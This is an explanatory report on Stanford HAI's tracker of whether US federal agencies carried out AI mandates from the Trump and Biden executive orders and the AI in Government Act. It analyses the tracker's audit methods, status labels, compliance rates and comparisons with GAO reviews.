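# Stanford's tracker of US executive actions on AI

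## What the tracker is and how it judges compliance

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* is a web page that gathers three studies of whether U.S. federal agencies carried out the duties on artificial intelligence that presidents and Congress had given them. HAI, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, produced all three with the RegLab, a Stanford research group led by the law professor Daniel Ho.

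The oldest is Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a white paper of 20 December 2022 that audits two executive orders and one statute from President Trump's first term. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho wrote it and presented a conference version the following summer. The conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), sets out the method in full.

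HAI and the RegLab then worked with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large general-purpose AI models, on a public spreadsheet that tracked President Biden's October 2023 AI order line by line. Caroline Meinhardt, HAI's policy research manager, wrote the accompanying 90-day analysis with Lawrence and Ho from the earlier audit and with Kevin Klyman, Hamzah Daud, Rohini Kosoglu and Daniel Zhang. Stanford HAI last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024 and closed the spreadsheet after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

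That same month HAI and the RegLab published a white paper with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The paper is narrower and covers whether agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers, published plans for following a 2024 White House memo on AI, and set aside money for the work.

Lawrence and colleagues check compliance to learn whether government can carry out what it has already decided, an ability political scientists call state capacity. Much of the debate on AI policy is instead about whether government should intervene. As a reason for doubt about that ability, they cite a study by Bolton, Potter and Thrower of 22,000 regulations that passed through White House review, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's own priority rules.

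Tracking compliance also matters because both Trump orders close with a clause denying that they create any right a private party could enforce in court. A citizen therefore cannot sue under the orders when an agency fails to publish a required document. Pressure to comply has to come from the White House, Congress or public attention, and all of these depend on somebody knowing what the agency did.

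### Executive orders and statutes

An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mostly to executive branch officials and agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders*, traces their legal force to the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution and to powers that Congress has delegated. An order based on either has the force of law, and agencies must follow it.

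Usually the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, circulates a draft order among the agencies concerned. Justice Department lawyers check its legality, the president signs it, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes it. The order provides no new money. Both Trump orders applied "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency could be given a duty without the staff to carry it out.

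Executive orders stay in force after a president leaves office, until a court strikes them down or a later president revokes them. Congress can also nullify those that rest on powers it delegated. A sitting president can revoke an order by signing a new one, without consulting the other branches. Richards gives the example of a rule about notices on union membership in federal contractors' workplaces, which George H. W. Bush issued in 1992, Clinton revoked in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated in 2001, and Obama revoked again in 2009.

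Only a later statute can undo a statute, so Congress can protect a duty from the next president by writing it into law. The Advancing American AI Act, which became law three days after the 2022 white paper appeared, did this for one of the duties the Stanford researchers had examined. The act, in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, requires OMB to make agencies keep and publish lists of their uses of AI for five years, even if the executive order that first required the lists is changed or revoked.

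### The four mandates

The AI Leadership Order is *Executive Order 13859*, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019. It made AI a priority in federal research budgets and called for technical standards, a trained workforce, and wider access to government data and computing power. It also gave OMB 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to submit Agency AI Plans for following that guidance.

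The Trustworthy AI Order, the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), dealt with the government's own use of AI, whereas the previous order dealt with the whole economy. Trump signed it on 3 December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. It set out nine principles, including that AI should be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. It also required each covered agency to publish a yearly AI use case inventory, a list of the ways it uses AI. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators.

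Congress passed the *AI in Government Act of 2020* as part of a large spending law enacted on 27 December 2020. The act created an AI Center of Excellence inside the General Services Administration, the agency that handles federal buildings and purchasing, and gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. Agencies then had to post either a plan for following the guidance or a written statement that they neither used AI nor expected to. The government's personnel office had 18 months to create or update a job category for AI work and to forecast how many such employees each agency would need.

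President Biden's order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dates from 30 October 2023 and is by far the largest of the four. It assigned tasks across the executive branch under eight principles, including safety and security, civil rights, and support for workers. Many of the tasks had deadlines counted in days. The order also told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful AI models to report on their training runs and safety tests.

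This report dates the orders by when they were signed. Lawrence and colleagues use the dates the Federal Register printed the two Trump orders, 14 February 2019 and 8 December 2020. The orders' deadlines run from signing, so using the publication dates moves them three days later for the first order and five for the second, a small difference compared with delays of many months.

### From legal text to a list of duties

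The researchers first searched each text for every action it requires of a federal body, signaled by phrases such as "shall publish", "shall review" and "shall consider". They listed each distinct duty as one requirement in a table. The two Trump orders and the act yielded 45 scored requirements, and the 2023 order alone yielded 150.

Splitting a legal text this way takes judgement, and splitting it differently would have changed the totals and therefore the percentages. In the AI Leadership Order, one subsection required OMB to invite public requests for better federal data and to investigate what stood in the way of using such data. The researchers counted this as two requirements, but they counted five broad objectives in the same order as one. In the tracker for the 2023 order, all eight guiding principles share one line.

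For each line, the 2022 audit recorded the legal text, the responsible official or agency, a summary of the expected result, any deadline, the type of requirement and its status. The later spreadsheet added columns for supporting agencies, related laws and any duty to consult the public.

The type depends on how definite the duty is:

- A time-boxed requirement must be met by a stated date. The AI Leadership Order gave an interagency committee on AI 180 days to send the president a report on cloud computing for AI research.
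- An open-ended requirement calls for a definite result but sets no date. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department had to define which models and computing clusters were powerful enough to fall under the reporting rules.
- An ongoing requirement is a continuing duty, often without any product to inspect, such as the instruction to research agencies to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority". Yearly processes without a fixed calendar date also went into this group.

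The labels largely determine how hard it is to judge compliance. It is easier to check whether a report due within 180 days has appeared than whether an agency has finished considering something, because consideration has no identifiable end point.

### Searching and assigning a status

In late October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues searched for public evidence on each line and recorded its status as of 23 November. For the two duties that applied to many agencies, the Agency AI Plans and the use case inventories, they followed a set routine of checking the web address where the document was supposed to be, running a web search with fixed terms, searching the agency's own site, and checking the library on AI.gov, the government's AI portal at the time. For the plans, they tried to search as an ordinary member of the public would, because they thought finding a document published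 for the public's benefit should not take an expert.

They then labelled each requirement as implemented, not implemented or not known. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they favoured the agencies, assuming that officials were at least making a good-faith effort. They counted late work as implemented, including the cloud computing report, which arrived about 16 months after its deadline. A continuing duty could also count if public information strongly suggested that agencies were acting on it, but a duty with no trace of action did not count as implemented.

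The team changed the labels for the 2023 order. By then the White House was publishing fact sheets that listed completed actions, so the team checked whether outsiders could confirm them. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a requirement counted as implemented only if there was public evidence separate from the fact sheet.

| What the evidence shows | 2022 audit | 2024 tracker |
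|---|---|---|
| Duty carried out | **Implemented**: the required result exists, even if late; for duties with no set product, strong public signs of action | **Implemented**: sufficient public evidence of full implementation, apart from the White House fact sheet |
| Duty partly carried out | No label of its own | **In progress**: partial completion, unclear extent, or a need for continuing action |
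| No confirmation | **Not implemented**: no public confirmation of a dated duty, or strong public signs that nobody acted | **Not verifiably implemented**: no conclusive public evidence of full implementation |
| Status unclear | **Not known**: public reporting absent or inconclusive | No label of its own |

The spreadsheet for the 2023 order has three status columns, one for the White House's account, one for the responsible agency's and one for what outsiders could verify. The three can differ, as they did for the reporting rule for AI developers. The White House listed it as done, and the Commerce Department announced that it was using its legal powers to demand the information. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply and because collecting the reports would be ongoing.

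"Separate" evidence could still come from government. The National Science Foundation's launch of a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power counted as implemented because the programme had a website and the foundation and its partners had announced it. The 2024 test is best understood as requiring something more concrete than a claim of completion.

Two labels in the 2022 rules overlap, a flaw that the later scheme avoids. A requirement with a deadline was "not implemented" if no public information confirmed that it had been met, and "not known" if there was no public reporting on it, so a requirement with no public trace fit both labels. The researchers often seem to have chosen between them by asking whether the requirement included publishing something. For example, OMB had to post a roadmap of its planned AI guidance, and when none appeared, they labeled the requirement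 "not implemented".

That does not explain every case. A council of agency technology chiefs had 45 days to publish a list of interagency groups, and the researchers labeled this requirement "not known". The personnel office had to send Congress a plan for the new AI job category but did not have to publish it, and the researchers labeled that requirement "not implemented". They may have had further evidence on either one, but the written rules alone do not determine which label applies. The line between the two labels is therefore unclear, and the share of requirements in the "implemented" group is the safer figure to use.

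### Why the percentages do not compare

The 2022 and 2024 success rates can't be compared to measure improvement, if only because the labels are defined differently. In 2022, research agencies' continuing duty to budget for AI counted as implemented because yearly budget documents showed them doing it. Under the 2024 rules, a duty that needs continuing action is "in progress", so the same conduct would raise the 2022 rate but not the 2024 rates.

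The rates also cover different groups of requirements. The 2022 rate covers all 45, whether or not they had deadlines or officials had claimed success. Stanford HAI reports that the headline rates for the 2023 order cover only requirements that were due and that the White House had declared complete, which numbered 21 at 90 days and 69 at 180 days. Counting only requirements that officials already call complete should favour a high rate for the 2023 order. However, the 2022 researchers checked nearly two years after the Trustworthy AI Order and more than three and a half years after the AI Leadership Order, so agencies had far longer to finish late, which should favour a higher 2022 rate.

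### The limit to public evidence

The tracker's assessments depend on what agencies disclose, so the researchers could not detect work that an agency completed but did not report. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted compliance as a result. They argue that missing documents are still informative because the mandates themselves required transparency and reporting. An inventory that exists only on an agency's internal server, where the public cannot find it, does not serve its purpose.

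The argument is convincing for the inventories and the Agency AI Plans, which OMB had told agencies to post on their websites. It is much weaker for duties that were internal from the start. Seven requirements with deadlines in the Trustworthy AI Order ended up as "not known". Six of these were tasks that involved no publication, such as naming a responsible official or sharing an inventory with other agencies, so a lack of public information about them is weak evidence of neglect.

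Officials also withhold some information deliberately. The AI Leadership Order allowed them to classify its action plan for protecting America's advantage in AI. The 2023 order required agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Stanford HAI acknowledges that even a list of agencies that had not finished their assessments could be sensitive, because it might reveal which of them were unprepared.

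## The 2022 audit of two Trump orders and one act

By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that federal bodies had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements (27 percent) in the two Trump orders and the AI in Government Act. They concluded that seven remained undone, and they could not tell from public evidence whether the other 26 were complete. If all 26 were, the true rate would be 84 percent, so 27 percent is a minimum.

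### Results for the 45 requirements

| Mandate | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| **Total** | **45** | **12 (27%)** | **26 (58%)** | **7 (16%)** |

These counts come from the detailed tables in the conference paper's appendix because the main text contains errors. The main text gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, not the 27 percent printed beside it. The headings "Implemented" and "Not Implemented" are swapped in the summary table, so it appears to show that agencies had met 67 percent of the Act's requirements when they had met 17 percent. The researchers left out a seventeenth requirement of the Trustworthy AI Order because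 its deadline had not yet passed.

Both the paper and Stanford HAI's summary of the earlier white paper lead with the claim that researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. The claim is true but imprecise, because the verified share was 39 percent for the AI Leadership Order alone and well below that overall.

Nine of the 12 successes fell under the AI Leadership Order. For example, research agencies prioritized AI in their yearly budgets, and the government's standards institute published a plan in August 2019 for taking part in AI standards work.

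Two of the other three successes came before the mandates that called for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later reviewed many of the same duties and could question officials and see internal documents. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the General Services Administration opened its AI Center of Excellence in autumn 2019, more than a year before the Act required one, and added an AI track to a fellowship programme in March 2020, nine months before the Trustworthy AI Order called for it.

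Much of the completed work was late. OMB's memo on regulating AI was due in August 2019 but was issued on 17 November 2020, and the report to the president on cloud computing appeared the same month. Lawrence and colleagues put both delays at about 16 months, though judging by the dates, they seem closer to 15. Because the due date for the Agency AI Plans was counted from the memo's publication, the delay also moved that date from early 2020 to May 2021.

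The researchers found no evidence that anyone had met the Act's four dated duties:

- The personnel office owed Congress a plan for a new AI job category by May 2021.
- OMB owed agencies a memo on buying and using AI by autumn 2021.
- Agencies owed the public their plans for following that memo by April 2022.
- The personnel office owed the job category itself, with estimates of staffing needs, by July 2022.

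Agencies could not have met the third duty, because OMB had not issued the memo they were supposed to follow. The researchers were wrong about the first duty. GAO found that the personnel office had sent Congress its plan in December 2021, seven months late but 11 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The researchers counted late work as implemented, so the total should have been 13 of 45, or 29 percent.

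GAO's review also clarifies the status of some requirements labelled "not known" under the Trustworthy AI Order. By September 2023, all 23 of the large civilian agencies it examined had named a responsible AI official. Ten had a plan for bringing their AI uses into line with the order or retiring them, two had a partial plan, and eight had none. The personnel office had neither listed the government's staff rotation programmes nor reported on how they could spread AI expertise, as the order required. Some of the completed work may date from after the Stanford search, but the "not known" requirements evidently included some that agencies had met and others they had neglected.

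### Whether deadlines helped

Lawrence and colleagues report that, under the two executive orders, agencies completed duties with deadlines at a higher rate than duties without them. The appendix tables support this by a small margin. Agencies had completed 7 of the 22 duties then due (32 percent) and 4 of the 17 without deadlines (24 percent). Two more completions among the duties without deadlines would have given that group the higher rate.

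The difference nearly disappears once the Act is included. Across all three mandates, agencies were credited with 7 of 26 duties with deadlines (27 percent) and 5 of 19 without (26 percent). Counting the personnel office's plan would raise the first figure to 31 percent, but one document is too little evidence to settle the question. The audit gives no good reason to think that a deadline makes an agency more likely to do the work.

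Deadlines made the work easier to check. The researchers reached a definite verdict on whether agencies had carried out 14 of the 26 duties with deadlines, but only 5 of the 19 without. All seven duties they marked "not implemented" had deadlines. This is partly because their rules let them mark a duty that way if it had a deadline and they found no public confirmation that it was done, but outsiders do need a deadline to judge whether a task is overdue.

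### Agency AI Plans

OMB's memo gave agencies a template for their plans. Agencies were to list their legal powers over AI, the AI-related information they collected from the bodies they regulate, their priority uses of AI, barriers to using AI, and any rules they were considering. They had to post the completed template on their websites by 17 May 2021.

It was unclear which agencies this covered. The AI Leadership Order had the heads of an interagency committee decide which agencies were "implementing agencies", and the duty applied to those that also had regulatory powers. The committee published no list, and when the researchers asked a member for one, they did not get it. They settled on 41 agencies: the Cabinet-level departments and agencies with regulatory powers, the 19 independent regulators, and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID).

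For each of the 41 agencies, the researchers checked the "/guidance" page on the agency's website, Google, the agency's own search engine and AI.gov. They searched for "response artificial intelligence OMB M-21-06" (M-21-06 is the memo's number), adding the agency's name on Google and AI.gov. A plan counted if any of the four searches found it. Five agencies (12 percent) had one. They were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and USAID. The Department of Transportation, whose branches regulate aircraft and car safety, had not posted one.

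The plans varied greatly in substance. The Energy Department wrote "None" in answer to every question. The health department identified 11 statutes that gave it direct or indirect power over AI, along with 32 collections of information, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. It was the only one of the five to identify any legal power to regulate AI.

The 88 percent failure rate depends on a guess that 41 agencies had to comply, which GAO's findings suggest was too high. The White House science office told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency and USAID were not among them, so two of the five published plans came from agencies that may have had no duty to write one. Only six designated agencies told GAO they had regulatory powers over AI, and two of those, Health and Human Services and Justice, had plans by September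 2023. Two of six is still a poor result, but much better than five of 41. However, the agencies GAO reviewed included almost no independent regulators, so six is not the full number.

### AI use case inventories

The Trustworthy AI Order applied to many more agencies. Lawrence and colleagues began with 278 bodies in a government sourcebook, then removed those the order exempted and those that no longer existed, which left 220. They searched for inventories by the same four routes, but changed the web address and search terms, and used AI.gov's list of inventories for the fourth route.

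They found no inventory for 168 of the 220, but they also calculated the rate for narrower groups:

| Agencies counted | Total | No inventory found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All covered agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All covered agencies, parent bodies only | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| More than 400 employees, parent bodies only | 37 | 21 | 57% |
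| Known AI use | 49 | 23 | 47% |
| Known AI use, parent bodies only | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Covered agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The choice of denominator matters because an agency that uses no AI has nothing to list. Neither the order nor the guidance on inventories specified whether such an agency had to post an empty inventory. The 76 percent therefore includes both agencies that neglected a duty and agencies that had nothing to report.

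Counting sub-agencies separately adds to the problem. The Justice Department published an inventory that listed uses by two of its 14 sub-agencies, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The researchers counted the other 12 as having no inventory, whether or not they used AI, although the department would have counted as compliant if treated as a single agency.

The 49 agencies with known AI use are a fairer test. A study that Ho co-wrote for the Administrative Conference had found in 2019 that each of them was using machine learning for a core function or considering it. That evidence was three years old by the time of the audit, and the researchers could not establish that two of the 23 parent bodies still had a reportable use. But AI had spread in the meantime, so most of the 49 very probably had something to list, yet 23 listed nothing.

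The last row covers the 22 large agencies named in a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over their finances. Seventeen of them had posted either an inventory of their AI uses or a statement that they had none. The 17 include the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose statement the researchers doubted because they had evidence that the department used AI.

A published inventory could also be badly incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security listed some uses of AI by one of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection, but left out the Traveler Verification Service. The agency uses this face recognition system to match travellers' faces as they enter and leave the country. It had already published six privacy assessments of the system and built a public website about it, so secrecy can hardly explain the omission. More likely, nobody connected that paperwork to the new inventory,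 or somebody decided that the system fell outside the order's definition of AI.

The Energy Department's inventory had a similar gap. It listed 45 uses from only three offices, although the department's fossil energy office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

### Capacity, vague mandates and other explanations

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of the technical staff and committed leaders that agencies needed to carry out the mandates. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry. Vague mandates added to the work, because each agency had to determine for itself whether it was covered, which of its systems counted as AI, and whether sub-agencies should report separately.

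They allow for other explanations. Officials may put less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop, and Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election. Agencies also have many tasks and may neglect those that nobody enforces or that seem remote from their main work. Some agencies had more to gain from complying than others. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 AI uses, perhaps partly to justify more funding for such work.

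The audit cannot show which of these accounts is right, because the researchers did not measure any agency's staffing, budget or leadership. They inferred weak capacity from poor results, but low priority would produce the same results. Their figures are some evidence against the idea that agencies were waiting for the orders to lapse, because agencies did no better under the AI in Government Act, a statute that a new president could not revoke.

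The reasons agencies gave GAO support several explanations. The Interior Department blamed a lack of resources for its missing Agency AI Plan, the personnel office pointed to competing demands from Congress, and the Agriculture Department said its AI work was mostly internal research. The evidence for vagueness is more direct, because the science office had no record of telling agencies that it had designated them under the AI Leadership Order, and some agencies did not know whether they had to write a plan.

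Another objection is that the audit gives every requirement equal weight. A list of interagency groups counts as much as government-wide rules on buying AI, so a single percentage can mislead. Lawrence and colleagues accept this and published their line-by-line results so that readers could apply their own weights. They add that the unfinished items included important ones, such as the rules on buying AI and the new job category. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that agencies had skipped only trivial duties, but the 27 percent figure still does not measure how much of the three mandates' purpose the government had achieved.

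### The response after publication

By July 2023, about six months after the white paper appeared, Lawrence and colleagues knew of at least eight agencies that had since posted an inventory or an explanation. Five were Cabinet departments: Treasury, Transportation, Interior, Education, and Housing and Urban Development. The other three were the Office of Personnel Management, the Small Business Administration and the General Services Administration.

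GAO published its review in December 2023. Of the 23 agencies it reviewed, 20 had prepared inventories for fiscal year 2022, listing a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. Eighteen had published theirs by September 2023, and GAO accepted that the others did not need to publish one.

GAO's findings are much more favorable than Stanford's, mainly because GAO looked only at large agencies and did so later. It also saw what agencies had sent to OMB. The Stanford researchers found no inventory from Education, the Treasury or the General Services Administration, but GAO counted all three among the agencies that had prepared one. Some of the inventories that seemed to be missing may have been prepared but not published.

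GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. Thirteen lacked required information, such as whether a system was already in use, and nine included a total of 277 research projects that the order had excluded. The State Department removed 15 entries after deciding that they were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one to each of the 15 agencies with flawed inventories to correct them. In May 2024, almost two years after the Act's deadline, GAO noted that the personnel office had finished its staffing estimates but had still not created or updated the AI job category.

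It is hard to say how much of this the Stanford audit caused. It did not prompt GAO's review, which began in April 2022, six months before the Stanford searches. It also did not prompt the law that made inventories a statutory requirement, which took effect three days after the white paper came out.

The audit may well have hurried the eight agencies that published after it, since the timing fits. But all eight were also among the 23 agencies that GAO was examining in the same months, and the order already required a new inventory every year. Lawrence and colleagues claim only that their research may have spurred some agencies to act. They note that nearly all the late publishers they knew of fell under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which could mean that White House pressure led them to publish.

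## The 2023 order: White House claims compared with public evidence

The 2023 order gave the Stanford researchers far more to check than the three earlier mandates combined. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), published 17 days after President Biden signed the order, counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies leading at least one of them. Offices in the White House's organization, the Executive Office of the President, led 25, and the Commerce Department led 24. Another 13 were assigned to all agencies or to loosely described groups, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research.

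Of the 150 requirements, 108 (72 percent) had a deadline. About 94 percent of the deadlines fell within a year, and nearly a fifth within 90 days. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines may have been short because agencies had already started much of the work, or because the White House wanted as much as possible finished before a new president could revoke the order. Deadlines were most common in the section on AI safety and security, where 90 percent of requirements had one, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy.

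Raw counts don't reflect the size and difficulty of each task, as Stanford HAI acknowledged. The State Department's duty to "consider publishing updates" to a list of skills used in visa decisions counts as one requirement, the same as the Commerce Department's duty to make the developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government. The largest group, 21 requirements, concerned hiring AI specialists into government, partly because federal hiring rules are so complicated that changing them takes many separate steps.

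### One requirement in three columns

The reporting rule for AI developers, section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, shows how the spreadsheet's three status columns could differ without anyone making a false statement.

The section told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from developers on three matters:

- their plans for training powerful models
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the companies protected them
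- the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm

Until the department set its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The department had until 28 January 2024 to impose the rule.

On 26 January, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that the department was surveying companies about new models and their safety results under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. Three days later, a White House fact sheet listed the duty as complete, and the department repeated its wording on social media. Stanford HAI coded the White House's account as "implemented" and the department's as "implemented / in progress", presumably because Raimondo had described the work as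 under way and the department later posted that it was complete.

Stanford HAI listed the outside evidence as "in progress". It pointed to the undisclosed company names, the continuing reports, and resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. It had found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May.

The order's wording favors the White House on this point. Its deadline was for requiring the reports, so the department would have met it by sending companies a demand by late January. But outsiders could not see the demand or learn who had received it, which is a good reason to withhold the label "implemented". The need for continuing reports is a weaker reason. If a duty stays "in progress" for as long as it needs continuing action, the department could never have earned "implemented", however well it administered the requirement.

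Stanford HAI also used the "in progress" label for a companion requirement that owners of very large computing clusters report them. The evidence for this requirement was weaker, because Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters.

### The first 90 days

On 29 January 2024, White House officials announced that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day actions, as the news site Axios (2024) reported that day. The accompanying fact sheet listed 29 actions. Stanford HAI matched them to 31 requirements, of which 21 were due by day 90, and checked those 21 against evidence available by 8 February:

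| Status | Requirements | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 11 | 52% |
| In progress | 8 | 38% |
| Not verifiably implemented | 2 | 10% |

Counting only finished requirements, the success rate is 11 of 21, or 52 percent. Including those in progress raises it to 19 of 21, or 90 percent. Stanford HAI led its February update with the 90 percent figure, but its later summary page uses 52 percent.

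The lower figure better measures how many White House claims outsiders could confirm, because the White House had said the tasks were complete, not just in progress. But it understates how well agencies performed, since it doesn't count continuing duties like the reporting rule as successes. The higher figure, 90 percent, is too generous because it counts some partly confirmed requirements as successes. One required the State Department to shorten visa processing for AI specialists and keep enough appointments available. The department widened the group of applicants who could skip an interview, but the researchers found no evidence on the rest of the task.

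A requirement could count as "implemented" before the policy took effect. For example, the order required the Commerce Department only to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large AI models. The department met this requirement by publishing a draft on 29 January.

The unconfirmed claims concerned transport. The White House fact sheet said the Department of Transportation had created a Cross-Modal Executive Working Group, which would work across different forms of transport, and had asked several councils and committees for advice on the safe use of AI. Stanford HAI found no specific information about either action beyond the fact sheet. The working group may well have existed. There was no obvious reason to keep it secret, and a web page announcing it would probably have been enough to confirm it.

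Stanford HAI found more evidence for an AI task force at the Department of Health and Human Services. A senior official told a House committee in December 2023 that the department had launched it, though his written testimony did not mention it. Stanford HAI eventually marked the task force "implemented" based on press reports and its own contact with the department. That evidence is probably sound, but the tracker usually relies on public sources, and readers can't check a private contact.

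Secrecy is easier to defend for the assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, because publishing them could have pointed attackers to weak spots. According to the White House, nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments covering every infrastructure sector. Stanford HAI marked the requirement "in progress." The Energy Department released a summary of its findings in April, but Stanford HAI kept the label because it had no conclusive evidence about the other agencies.

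Some indirect evidence appears elsewhere in the same spreadsheet. Homeland Security based its April safety guidelines for infrastructure operators on an analysis of assessments that agencies had completed in January. This is still the government's own account, but it is more specific than the fact sheet and makes it likely that the agencies had done the work.

The fact sheet also covered ten requirements that had no deadline or were not yet due. Stanford HAI verified that four had been implemented, found five in progress, and could not confirm one. The White House had therefore claimed more than the public could confirm about some requirements. Stanford HAI also found early work on eight more requirements that the fact sheet left out.

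### The 180-day deadline

Another 48 deadlines fell between day 90 and day 180, which was 27 April 2024. Two days later, the White House announced that agencies had finished every 180-day task "on schedule", according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action on AI in Accordance with AI EO* (2024). Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) also reported the White House's claim that agencies were meeting all their deadlines.

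Stanford HAI could confirm 49 (71 percent) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House had declared complete. These 69 appear to be all the requirements then due (21 plus 48), including some that the fact sheets never mentioned individually but that the White House's claim to have finished everything would cover.

The summary of the 180-day update gives no breakdown of the other 20, but the spreadsheet accounts for most of them. These are the final statuses for requirements due by day 180 in four of the order's main sections:

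| Section of the order | Due by day 180 | Implemented | In progress | Not verifiably implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Innovation and competition | 22 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Workers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Civil rights | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **42** | **27** | **8** | **7** |

If the 180-day update used the same statuses, these 15 unconfirmed requirements leave only five for the rest of the order.

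In the safety section, Stanford HAI found at least some sign of work on every requirement then due. The Defense Department had to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study how AI affects the risk of biological attacks. The White House reported a signed contract. The academies' website showed that they were choosing a committee, so the researchers marked the requirement "in progress". The 120-day deadline was for signing the contract, so the department may have met it even though the study had barely begun.

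Several of the seven requirements marked "not verifiably implemented" called for work that could be done without leaving a public record, so the label does not necessarily mean a deadline was missed. Two required the State Department to "consider" writing new criteria for the visa skills list and to "consider" updating the list itself. The Labor Department had to send the president a report on help for workers displaced by AI, but the order did not require it to publish the report. A working group on policing had to identify good hiring practices and share them. The White House said all four were done, and the lack of public evidence is little help in judging whether they were.

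The case for real neglect is stronger for the other three, which also concerned immigration:

- The State Department had to consider letting foreign researchers and science students renew their visas inside the United States.
- It also had to establish a programme to attract AI talent from abroad.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to review immigration routes for AI experts and start any policy changes it thought necessary.

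Stanford HAI recorded no statement on these requirements from the White House or the responsible department by 31 May, over a month after the deadline. The recruitment programme is the most suspicious gap, since people abroad have to be able to see a programme meant to attract them. But Homeland Security's website claimed in late April that it had clarified several of the immigration routes. Stanford HAI accepted that claim as proof that a related requirement with no deadline had been met, so it could reasonably have given the department partial credit here.

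The researchers' standards also varied elsewhere. Homeland Security had to publish a guide to working in the United States in several languages, and they withheld full credit partly because the website had no apparent way to switch languages. But they gave the Labor Department full credit for advice to employers that omitted the risk of losing jobs to AI, which the order required the advice to cover. They also marked the Energy Department's work on AI tools for science "implemented", although they described it as in progress in the note beside the label. The 71 percent figure should therefore not be read as exact, though changing one or two labels would move it by only one to three percentage points.

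A verified requirement may still have been met late. The Department of Housing and Urban Development announced its guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing advertisements on 2 May, five days after the deadline and three days after the White House had listed it as issued. Stanford HAI marked the requirement "implemented" because it applies that label to any work that exists, regardless of when it appeared.

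### GAO's review with access to agency records

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (September 2024) reported a much better result for a small part of the order. GAO examined 13 requirements and concluded that agencies had fully implemented all of them. It chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, had clear deliverables, and affected the management of AI or the hiring of AI specialists across government.

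As in its 2023 review, GAO had access to internal documents and officials, this time including an assistant to the president and OMB's adviser on AI policy. GAO notes that Stanford was doing similar work from public data. The difference in access mattered most for internal tasks. OMB gave GAO the invitation to the first meeting of a council of Chief AI Officers as evidence that it had convened the council in December 2023. A board that funds technology upgrades had 30 days to consider giving priority to AI projects. Officials told GAO that the board's members had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. The board invited agencies to submit AI proposals the following February, but outsiders could not tell from that invitation whether the discussion had taken place on time.

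In February 2024, Stanford HAI marked the government's AI hiring drive "in progress" because nobody outside the government knew its scale. OMB later told GAO that agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and related jobs since the order and were on course to add 94 more by the summer.

GAO left out duties without a clear product, which are the hardest to complete and judge, so a perfect score was easier to reach than it would have been on the whole order. GAO also accepted some unfinished work. For example, OMB had to issue yearly instructions for the AI use case inventories, and GAO counted this as fully implemented based on instructions from early 2023, before the order existed, and a draft update from March 2024. Under Stanford's definitions, a duty that recurs every year would normally be "in progress".

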